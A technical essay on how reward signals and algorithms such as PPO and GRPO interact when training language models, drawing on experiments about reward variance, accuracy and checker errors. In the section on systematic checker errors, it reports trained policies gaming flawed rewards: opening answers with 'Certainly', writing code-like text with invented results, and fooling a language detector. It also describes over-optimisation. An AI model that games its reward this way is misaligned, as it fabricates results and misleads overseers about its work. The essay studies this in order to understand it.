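# Reward signal or algorithm? Explaining performance gaps between systems trained with the same PPO

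## What is being compared when two systems share PPO?

Developers train a modern language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text and then, usually, to imitate good answers. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, each answer gets a score from some source of feedback, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate that this stage and the fine-tuning around it grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026.

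Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) first tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. With language models, the feedback can come from people, another AI model, a program that checks answers, or a crude rule. When two models are trained with PPO on different feedback and one turns out better, the difference in feedback does not always explain the gap, because PPO behaves differently under different rewards.

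Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) report a case of this kind in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen1.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on Chinese primary-school maths and then trained copies of it with the same PPO code. One copy was rewarded by a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which was preferable. Another was rewarded by a program that extracted the final answer and compared it with the correct one. The copy trained with the network scored 84.1% on the Ape210K benchmark and 92.3% on CMATH, a similar benchmark. The copy trained with the program scored 82.1% and 90.8%.

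The result is odd because the copy trained on an automatic check of its answers did worse on tests graded by the same kind of check. Zhang and colleagues note that two earlier maths projects had found the same. The learned scores may have carried more information than a simple right or wrong, or PPO's settings may have suited graded scores better than all-or-nothing ones. Zhang and colleagues also kept the best saved version from each run, which could have favoured either side. The test scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

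### The training loop

PPO treats the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs $y$ for each input $x$. The usual notation is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. One round of training goes like this:

1. The current policy writes an output for each prompt in a batch, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.
2. The reward signal assigns each output a number, $r(x,y)$. In most set-ups this number arrives once, at the last token.
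3. A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, computes how probable it would have found the same tokens. The trainer subtracts a cost from the reward wherever the current policy favours a token more than the reference does. This is the KL penalty.
4. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward to expect at each point in the output. Comparing its predictions with what arrived gives an advantage for every token.
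5. The optimiser makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less so, in limited steps. It also corrects the critic's predictions. Then the updated policy writes a fresh batch.

The second and third steps define what training tries to maximise:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

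Here $D$ is the set of prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference distribution and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

This objective has an exact solution, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give as

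$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. No algorithm appears in the formula. If training always reached this optimum, two systems with the same starting point, prompts and $\beta$ could differ only because of their rewards. Real runs take a finite number of noisy steps towards it, and that leaves room for the algorithm to matter. The reward and $\beta$ also enter only as a ratio, so the same $\beta$ can be a tight leash under one reward and a loose one under another.

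The advantage in step 4 says how much better things went than the policy was expected to do. Suppose a correct answer earns 1. If the critic had predicted 0.6, the advantage is about 0.4; if it had predicted 0.95, the same answer yields only 0.05 and barely changes the policy. PPO usually spreads this calculation over the tokens by generalised advantage estimation:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots,\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

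In this formula, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$ after the KL penalty, and $V$ is the critic's prediction. The discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic's intermediate predictions. A lower value usually makes the estimate less noisy but more affected by the critic's errors.

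Step 5 maximises the clipped objective of Schulman and colleagues:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The token at position $t$ is $a_t$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch, so $\rho_t$ measures how much the token's probability has changed since then. The clip function keeps $\rho_t$ within $\epsilon$ of 1. For a token with a positive advantage, an old probability of 0.10 and $\epsilon=0.2$, the objective rises until the new probability reaches 0.12 and is flat after that, so the token adds nothing more to the gradient in this round. If the advantage is negative, this happens when the probability falls to 0.08. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring runs on a scale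 where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO with $\epsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82, while the same method without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39.

PPO is no longer the automatic choice for language models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and open-source developers then largely abandoned critics, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026). GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but samples several outputs for each prompt instead of using a critic. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the output shares it. Later relatives such as GSPO and CISPO mostly change the ratio or the clipping. Interest in critics has since revived. Across more than 1,200 training runs, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* found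 that neither PPO nor GRPO was better everywhere. PPO generally led with small batches, while GRPO often matched or beat it with large ones. Any of these algorithms can use a learned or a program-checked reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) points out.

### How feedback becomes a number

PPO needs a number for each output, and human preferences take the most work to convert. Annotators see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, typically a language model with a new final layer that produces a single score, then learns to predict their choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

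$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, which is 73% when the reward for $y_w$ is higher by 1. Liu and colleagues note that only differences in reward matter, so adding a constant to every reward would fit the data equally well, and the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. Training a policy against a reward model like this is the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

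An AI judge can replace the annotators in those comparisons, or it can score outputs directly during training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) scores outputs directly, using a language model to check each response against a list of criteria and training on its verdicts. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) isn't given the reference answer, so it can also score problems that have none.

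A verifiable reward comes from a rule or program. The research institute Ai2 named the approach in *Tulu 3* (2024). Ai2 kept the KL-regularised objective but replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. For maths problems, the function compared final answers with known ones; for instruction-following, it tested whether the text met a stated constraint. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists as advantages that the score is the same every time, costs almost nothing to compute, and flattery does not raise it. However, no program can check the responses to most open-ended requests.

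Some rewards also grade the intermediate steps of an answer. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues had an AI judge award partial credit for each of five components of the solution to one competition problem. In *ScalePRM* (2025), step-level rewards led to an average of 41.13% on three maths benchmarks, compared with 38% for a reward that checked only the final answer. Researchers also use very crude rewards, such as credit for correct formatting or even random numbers, but mainly as controls.

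Each of these is a proxy reward, which training raises in the hope of also raising the ground-truth reward. The proxy can quickly improve much more than the ground truth does. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a GRPO experiment on grade-school maths in which one model was rewarded only for format. It produced the right format 97% of the time, but its accuracy gain over the untrained model was only a third of the gain made by a model trained on an exact answer check, which reached 44.4% accuracy.

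The ground truth in an experiment is often a stand-in too. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* distinguishes an ideal judge that nobody has, strong "golden" judges that grade the finished policies, and the cheaper judge that supplies the training reward. The golden judges may share biases with the cheaper one, and a policy that exploits those biases would then look better than it is. This problem is smaller in Zhang and colleagues' maths case, where the correct answers are known. However, the proxy apparently closer to the ground truth produced the weaker model there, so reward quality must depend on more than closeness.

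### What else can differ

Two runs that share an update rule can differ in much besides the reward, including the starting model. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which already produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. The reward was the same, but the smaller model almost never wrote anything that earned it.

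Clay and colleagues also trained models on random rewards and found that the effect depended on the prompts. A narrow set of maths problems could improve maths performance if the model already favoured the correct answers, while a broad set of prompts made the outputs more random and degraded the model's abilities.

Then there are compute and settings. Ai2 used PPO with a learned reward model and with verifiable rewards, and published both configurations in *Tulu 3*:

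| Setting | Learned reward model | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|
| Total episodes (outputs sampled) | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Update iterations per batch | 1 | 4 |
| Maximum response length, in tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 (1,024 for runs on GSM8K alone) |
| Range of $\beta$ tried | four values from 0.01 to 0.05 | four values from 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Clipping range $\epsilon$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Batch size | 224 | 224 (640 for the 70B model) |

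Ai2 had no reason to match the settings in the columns, since the runs served different purposes. But anyone who used their results to compare the two rewards would also be comparing training length, data reuse, the limit on response length, and how far the policy could move from its starting model. The critic's starting weights also made a difference. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, starting the critic as a copy of a reward model gave better results than starting it as a copy of the policy.

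Systems can also differ in how their stopping point was chosen, which is easy to overlook. Ai2 evaluated its 8B model every 100 training steps and released the checkpoint, or saved copy, with the best combined results on two benchmarks. With another rule, Ai2 could have selected a different model from the same run. Runs also differ by chance, because each one learns from outputs it samples itself.

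### The attribution question

Let $S(R,A,C)$ be the average ground-truth score of policies trained with reward $R$, algorithm $A$ and conditions $C$, where $C$ covers the starting model, prompts, compute, settings and stopping rule. The average is over repeated runs. A comparison of two finished systems estimates

$$S(R_1,A_1,C_1)-S(R_2,A_2,C_2)$$

whereas the effect of the reward is

$$S(R_1,A,C)-S(R_2,A,C)$$

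To isolate the effect of the reward, we need to know what a system's score would have been if only the reward had changed. For most pairs of published systems, nobody has trained the model that would show this, so a new experiment is needed. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable* (2026) comes close to the required design. It includes two PPO runs on a model that answers questions about images, with the same initial weights, data and optimiser settings. One run rewards correct answers, and the other uses a reward that also accounts for how verifiable an answer is. A parallel pair of GRPO runs isolates the effect of the reward less well, because the new reward came with a change in how the algorithm normalises advantages.

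Adding a run with random rewards shows how much improvement comes from the training procedure when the reward carries no information. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, this run used the same data, number of steps and optimiser as the others, and its gain of 0.65 points was not statistically significant. The AI judge and the answer key both produced real improvements, and their results were indistinguishable from each other.

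Even a perfectly matched comparison measures the effect of the reward under only one algorithm. Zhang and colleagues repeated their maths comparison with a modified PPO that samples several outputs per prompt and trains on a selection, weighted towards the highest-scoring one. The learned reward model won again, this time by 3.9 points on CMATH instead of 1.5. Both figures measure the reward's contribution, each for its own version of PPO.

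## What makes one reward signal better than another?

If the algorithm and all other conditions stay fixed, the better of two rewards is the one that produces policies with a higher ground-truth score. Developers can only find this out by training, so they try to predict it from properties they can measure beforehand. They usually use ranking accuracy, the share of output pairs that the reward puts in the right order. But the outcome also depends on how much the reward's scores differ across the outputs the policy is likely to write, and on whether its errors are random or systematic. Other factors are whether the reward gives credit only at the end or along the way, and whether the policy ever reaches the outputs that earn credit.

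### Accuracy and variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define the accuracy of a reward $r$ on a prompt $x$ as

$$\text{acc}_x(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y')\big)\big]\Big]$$

Here $r_G$ is the ground-truth reward, the average runs over some chosen collection of output pairs, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Only the order of the scores matters. Reward variance measures their separation:

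$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs that the policy writes independently. It depends on the policy, so the same reward can have high variance for one model and low variance for another. The formula does not include the ground truth.

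Suppose a policy has only four possible outputs for some prompt, and a developer can choose between two rewards, P and Q:

| Output | Probability under the policy | Ground truth | Reward P | Reward Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.1 |

The four outputs form six pairs. P orders all six correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. Q reverses outputs 1 and 2 and also outputs 3 and 4, which leaves it with 67%. The average score is about 0.51 under P and 0.50 under Q, and the variances are

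$$\text{P: }\;0.1(0.492)^2+0.4(0.012)^2+0.4(0.008)^2+0.1(0.508)^2\approx 0.050$$

$$\text{Q: }\;0.1(0.4)^2+0.4(0.5)^2+0.4(0.5)^2+0.1(0.4)^2=0.232$$

P has the lower variance because it hardly distinguishes outputs 2 and 3, which make up 80% of what the policy writes.

The difference affects how fast the policy improves. In the simplest kind of policy, every output has its own adjustable logit (the raw score that softmax turns into a probability). With exact gradients and no KL penalty, such a policy's average ground-truth reward initially rises at the rate $\sum_y \pi(y)^2A_G(y)A_r(y)$, where $A_G$ and $A_r$ are an output's advantages under the ground truth and the training reward. The rate is 0.0056 for P and 0.036 for Q, so Q, the less accurate reward, improves the policy more than six times as fast at first. After long training the order reverses, because Q gives its highest score to output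 2, worth 0.7, while P gives it to output 1, worth 1.0.

### Why low variance slows learning

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of the first half of this example. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed for the average reward on some prompt to rise by $\gamma$. The result holds whether that average uses the proxy or the ground truth:

$$t_\gamma\;\geq\;c\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

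The variance is the training reward's variance under the starting policy $\pi_{\theta(0)}$, averaged over the training prompts. The factor $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum output length and how strongly the network's logits respond to changes in its weights. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The inequality gives only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

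The proof starts from the advantages. When all the likely outputs score nearly the same, their advantages are close to zero, and so is the gradient. Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the gradient, which rules out a slow start followed by rapid acceleration. Their analysis assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

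A highly accurate reward can still train a policy slowly, because squeezing its scores together leaves their order, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy with a separate logit for each output, some perfectly accurate reward takes arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement. Another reward ranks almost every pair wrongly but works much faster. It gives one good output a high score and every other output a low one, and the time it needs is roughly proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the policy's initial probability of writing the good output. At almost any level of accuracy, some rewards train quickly and others slowly, so the theorem does not imply that accurate rewards tend to be slow.

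Multiplying all the scores by 10 would raise their variance a hundredfold without adding information. The gradient estimated from a handful of samples is noisy, and multiplying the scores enlarges the noise as much as the signal. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change their results.

### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with seven rewards. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the ground truth. Five of the rewards were new reward models trained on ArmoRM's preferences between pairs of outputs. The share of prompts whose pairs came from Pythia itself ranged from 100% to 0%, and the remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The other two rewards were ArmoRM itself and a version of ArmoRM with its scores moved closer together but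 kept in the same order. All the rewards had the same overall scale.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100% Pythia pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
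| Reward model, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Each reward was used in three training runs of six epochs (passes through the prompts). Training on the squeezed reward raised the ground-truth score significantly more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the ground-truth score even more than training on the unmodified ground truth did. This lead was temporary, because with longer training on a proxy the ground-truth score levelled off sooner and could fall.

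After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in ground-truth reward was 0.834. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain, at −0.283 when measured on Pythia's outputs and −0.507 on UltraFeedback's. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.940.

These correlations come from very few rewards, and the squeezed one has a large influence on them. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with gains and that the sign depends on which rewards are compared. Variance and accuracy on Pythia's outputs rank the five trained reward models in the same order, so we can't tell from those five which of the two mattered. The comparison between the squeezed and unsqueezed versions of the ground truth is stronger evidence because both versions rank every output identically.

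The runs also used RLOO rather than PPO. RLOO has no critic and compares each output's reward with the average for the other outputs to the same prompt. Razin and colleagues chose it because it needs far less compute. Their theorem concerns the gradient of the objective, which PPO is also meant to follow, but it does not cover PPO's clipping or its critic's errors, so the size of the effect could differ under PPO.

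High variance alone does not make a reward signal better. A random reward of 0 or 1, with equal probability, has a variance of 0.25, the maximum for that scale, but provides no information about the task. A second experiment, with four publicly available reward models, showed a milder form of this problem. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, the ground-truth reward did not rise to match.

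### Errors that help and errors that harm

Accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) argues that some errors do no damage and others speed up learning. Four of the researchers behind the Pythia experiment also worked on this paper.

The argument depends on where probability goes during training. In the simple policy with one logit per output, each logit changes at the rate

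$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y)=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. An output gains by being common as well as by being good. One of the simulations has five outputs: the best scores 1, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and three bad ones score −1. The starting policy writes the best output 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and the bad ones 45%. The average reward is then exactly 0, so the best output's logit rises at a rate of $0.05\times1=0.05$ and the mediocre output's at $0.5\times0.8=0.40$, eight times as fast. Because probabilities must sum to one, the best output actually becomes rarer at first. The policy soon writes the mediocre output almost every time. Nearly everything it writes then scores 0.8, the reward variance collapses, and learning stalls.

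Now suppose the reward wrongly gives the mediocre output −1. The error helps, because the average reward starts at −0.9 and only the best output has a positive advantage, so its probability rises from the first step. Initial reward variance would have predicted the opposite, since it is 0.82 with the correct scores and 0.19 with the error. Learning is slower with the correct scores because the variance collapses during training, which a measurement taken beforehand would not show.

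Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output's initial probability, $p$, is small enough. Training takes time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$ with the correct reward and at most order $p^{-1}$ with the erroneous one. These exponents are close, so the bounds guarantee a large ratio between the two times only when $p$ is tiny. In the simulations, though, the delay was already visible at $p = 5\%$.

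The theorem also assumes that the outputs have nothing in common. In a real network, making one answer more probable also affects similar answers. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, rewarding it need not delay learning the best answer and may even be necessary. If the two answers require opposite changes to the weights, the delay gets worse and the policy may never reach the best answer.

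From this analysis, Shang and colleagues sort errors by their effect on the ground-truth reward:

| Effect | Error in the reward | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad output scores higher than the best one | Training moves the policy towards the bad output |
| Harmful | A common bad output gets a middling score | The policy stalls there before reaching anything better |
| Benign | An output other than the best gets a wrong score below the policy's average | The output generally loses probability anyway |
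| Benign | An output that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | It contributes almost nothing to the gradient |
| Beneficial | A mediocre output, more common than the best, gets a low score | The policy avoids stalling there |

Every row depends on the policy as well as the reward. A reward error on a given output may be harmless for a model that rarely writes it but harmful for one that writes it often.

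### Predicting the result of training

Shang and colleagues turned this into a modified measure, harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever a reward scores the worse output of a pair above the better one. Harm-aware accuracy counts such a case as an error only if the worse output also scores at least as high as the policy's average for that prompt. They tested the measure by training four language models with 13 reward models each, again with RLOO and with ArmoRM as the ground truth, and repeated every combination three times.

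Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy. For both Llama models in the study, choosing the reward with the highest harm-aware accuracy would have picked the best of the 13. Choosing by ordinary accuracy would have lost 26% of the best available gain for the larger Llama model and 18% for the smaller. But for OLMo-2-1B-SFT, choosing by harm-aware accuracy would have lost 22%, compared with 16% for ordinary accuracy. Across all the reward models, the rank correlation with gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Weighting each pair by how likely the policy was to write its outputs did not consistently help. Measuring accuracy on a public benchmark's prompts instead of the training prompts made the predictions much worse.

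Two of the 13 reward models show what the measure misses. The table gives the change in ground-truth reward after training with each, and its rank among the 13:

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | internlm2-1_8b-reward | Harm-aware accuracy of internlm2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.374 (1st) | +0.220 (13th) | 89.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | +0.457 (1st) | −1.945 (13th) | 85.0% |
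| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.218 (11th) | +0.281 (1st) | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | +2.257 (1st) | −0.969 (13th) | 83.2% |

The internlm2 reward model was the best choice for OLMo but severely damaged the smaller Llama model. Its harm-aware accuracy was almost the same for both, and its ordinary accuracy was 82.8% in all four cases, so neither measure predicted the failure. One possible reason is that both measures evaluate the reward model on a fixed set of outputs, while a policy in training can move to outputs outside that set, where the reward may be badly wrong.

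Razin and colleagues had already proved that the best reward can depend on the starting policy, even between policies of equal average quality. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, and one reward gives a high score only to the first while another gives a high score only to the second. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer but almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward and very slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy with the opposite habits.

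### Random and systematic errors

Program-checked rewards are sometimes wrong too. A unit test can pass a faulty program, and an answer checker can reject a correct answer because of its format. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls such errors random if, among equally correct outputs, they occur independently of the prompt and the response. It calls them systematic if they depend on some property of the response, such as a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid only systematic errors.

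Random errors weaken the signal in a predictable way. Let $\rho^+$ be the rate at which a checker accepts wrong answers and $\rho^-$ the rate at which it rejects correct ones. With $r^*$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^++(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

The first term is the same for every output, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The second term shrinks the difference between correct and wrong answers. With $\rho^+=0.1$ and $\rho^-=0.2$, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so the difference is 0.7 instead of 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studied such errors by randomly flipping the verdicts on Python programs during GRPO training. According to the summary in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), perfect learning remains possible as long as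 the factor $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ is positive, but training collapses if it is negative.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) drew fresh noise every time a prompt came up, so it did not model the persistent blind spots that real checkers may have. A wrong answer key, for example, rewards the same wrong answer every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the view that training tolerates noise well. It attributes one earlier finding in favour of that view mainly to correct answers that had remained in the supposedly noisy data.

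Egashira and colleagues compared the two types of error. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers with a variant of GRPO and added specific faults to an otherwise perfect checker. With the perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random noise delayed learning but made little difference to the final result. A checker that rejected correct answers in a common format had a similar effect, since the policy learned to avoid the format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only caused a longer delay, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to produce answers that the language detector misclassified.

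Wrongly accepting bad answers did more damage. One checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly". The policy learned to begin with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but its accuracy plateaued at a lower level because every output then earned full reward. When the checker accepted any output containing "python" instead, the policy learned to write code-like text followed by invented results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Both checkers had the same kind of fault, but the results differed because of what else the policy tended to write along with each word.

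The overall error rate did not predict the damage either. A checker that accepted answers within a set distance above or below the correct one led to a plateau. When Egashira and colleagues limited the fault to one side, the checker initially accepted fewer wrong answers, but the trained policies were worse, especially OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided fault pushed the policy towards systematic over- or underestimates. These results come from a simple task with artificial faults, and none of the runs used PPO.

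### Partial credit, timing and coverage

Another weakness of a right-or-wrong reward, even with a perfect checker, is that nearly every output gets the same score on problems that are very easy or very hard for the policy. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a 50% success rate but about 0.05 at 95% and 0.005 at 0.5%. Low variance may explain why Zhang and colleagues found that a learned reward beat an exact answer check on Chinese school maths. Their model already solved most of the problems, and a learned reward could still separate one correct answer from another. They did not measure reward variance, so this remains a conjecture.

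Partial credit can help when success is rare. On the competition problem that Clay and colleagues studied, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 4% of the time. Training raised this to 10% with a right-or-wrong reward and to 92% with credit for parts of the solution. This is close to a best case, since they designed the reward for that one problem. When they used partial credit on a version of the model first trained to avoid the correct answer, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem.

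In other cases partial credit does harm, as the analysis of mediocre outputs suggests. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints on its answers, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, the half-point reward could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. With the all-or-nothing reward, about half the runs learned both constraints and the rest learned neither. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

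The two studies are compatible. Partial credit is most useful when the policy almost never succeeds completely and the partial successes lead towards a full solution. It is riskier when the policy can collect an easy part of the reward and stop there.

A reward can give partial credit and still arrive as a single number at the end. Clay and colleagues used such a reward for their film-quotation task, scoring each output by how few edits would turn it into the target. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached a success rate of nearly 50%, whereas it had failed when only exact matches earned credit. Scores for individual steps add information about where an answer went right or wrong, which the algorithm otherwise has to estimate, but they also give the policy more scores to exploit. Rewarding closeness to the target has a drawback too. A version of the model that already produced the quotation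 fairly often did better with a reward for exact matches, probably because the edit-based reward gave near misses almost as much credit as exact matches.

### How the algorithm changes what counts

So far, the spacing between scores has mattered because the algorithms use it. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha et al., 2026) replaces GRPO's advantages with ones based only on rank. The highest-scoring output in a group gets an advantage of 2, the lowest gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. If a group contained the four outputs from the earlier example, reward P, which orders them perfectly, would produce advantages of 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. Outputs 2 and 3 differ by only a fiftieth of P's range, but their advantages differ by a third of the advantage range, so P's poor separation no longer matters.

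Choi and colleagues reasoned that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of their scores should be more reliable than the gaps between them. In their tests on summarisation and chat with learned reward models, the rank-based method generally did better than GRPO at the same training step, and it matched GRPO's final reward in fewer steps. One drawback is that the method enlarges small differences even when they are only noise. Because algorithms differ in how they treat small differences, a reward whose scores are well ordered but close together could work well with one algorithm and poorly with another.

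Accuracy also matters more the longer training lasts. An inaccurate reward may produce quick early gains, but it makes over-optimisation more likely, in which the proxy keeps rising while the ground truth falls. In the Pythia experiment, Razin and colleagues found that accurate rewards usually needed less movement from the starting policy to reach a given ground-truth score. They also found that reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback's outputs but not on the policy's own worked poorly for training and tended to cause over-optimisation. Accuracy figures are therefore most useful when measured on outputs like those the policy will produce during training.

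Only accuracy matters for best-of-N sampling, which does no training and simply keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs. A perfectly accurate reward always picks the best output in the sample, however small its margin, so no other reward can do better. Although Q is the better reward for a short training run, P is better for choosing among finished answers. With four samples from the policy in the earlier example, the selected outputs average a ground-truth value of 0.78 under P and 0.68 under Q.

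## Does running the same PPO code hold the algorithm fixed?

Running the same PPO code only partly holds the algorithm fixed. The code and settings fix the formulas and constants, such as a KL coefficient of 0.05 or a clipping range of 0.2, but the effect of those constants depends on the size, spread and shape of the rewards.

### Reward scale and the KL penalty

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant $c$ has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing the KL coefficient by $c$:

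$$\mathbb{E}[c\,r]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}=c\Big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{\beta}{c}D_{\text{KL}}\Big)$$

The factor outside the bracket does not change which policy is best, so tripling the reward at $\beta=0.05$ gives the same best policy as keeping the original reward and lowering $\beta$ to about 0.017.

The consequences grow exponentially. Taking the formula for the ideal policy at two outputs and dividing one by the other gives

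$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

With $\beta=0.05$, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better output by $e^2$, or about 7, and a gap of 0.3 multiplies them by $e^6$, or about 400. If the starting model writes the worse output 100 times as often as the better one, then, counting only these two outputs, the ideal policy writes the better one 7% of the time with the smaller gap and 80% with the larger. Two reward models could rank every output identically and still differ this much.

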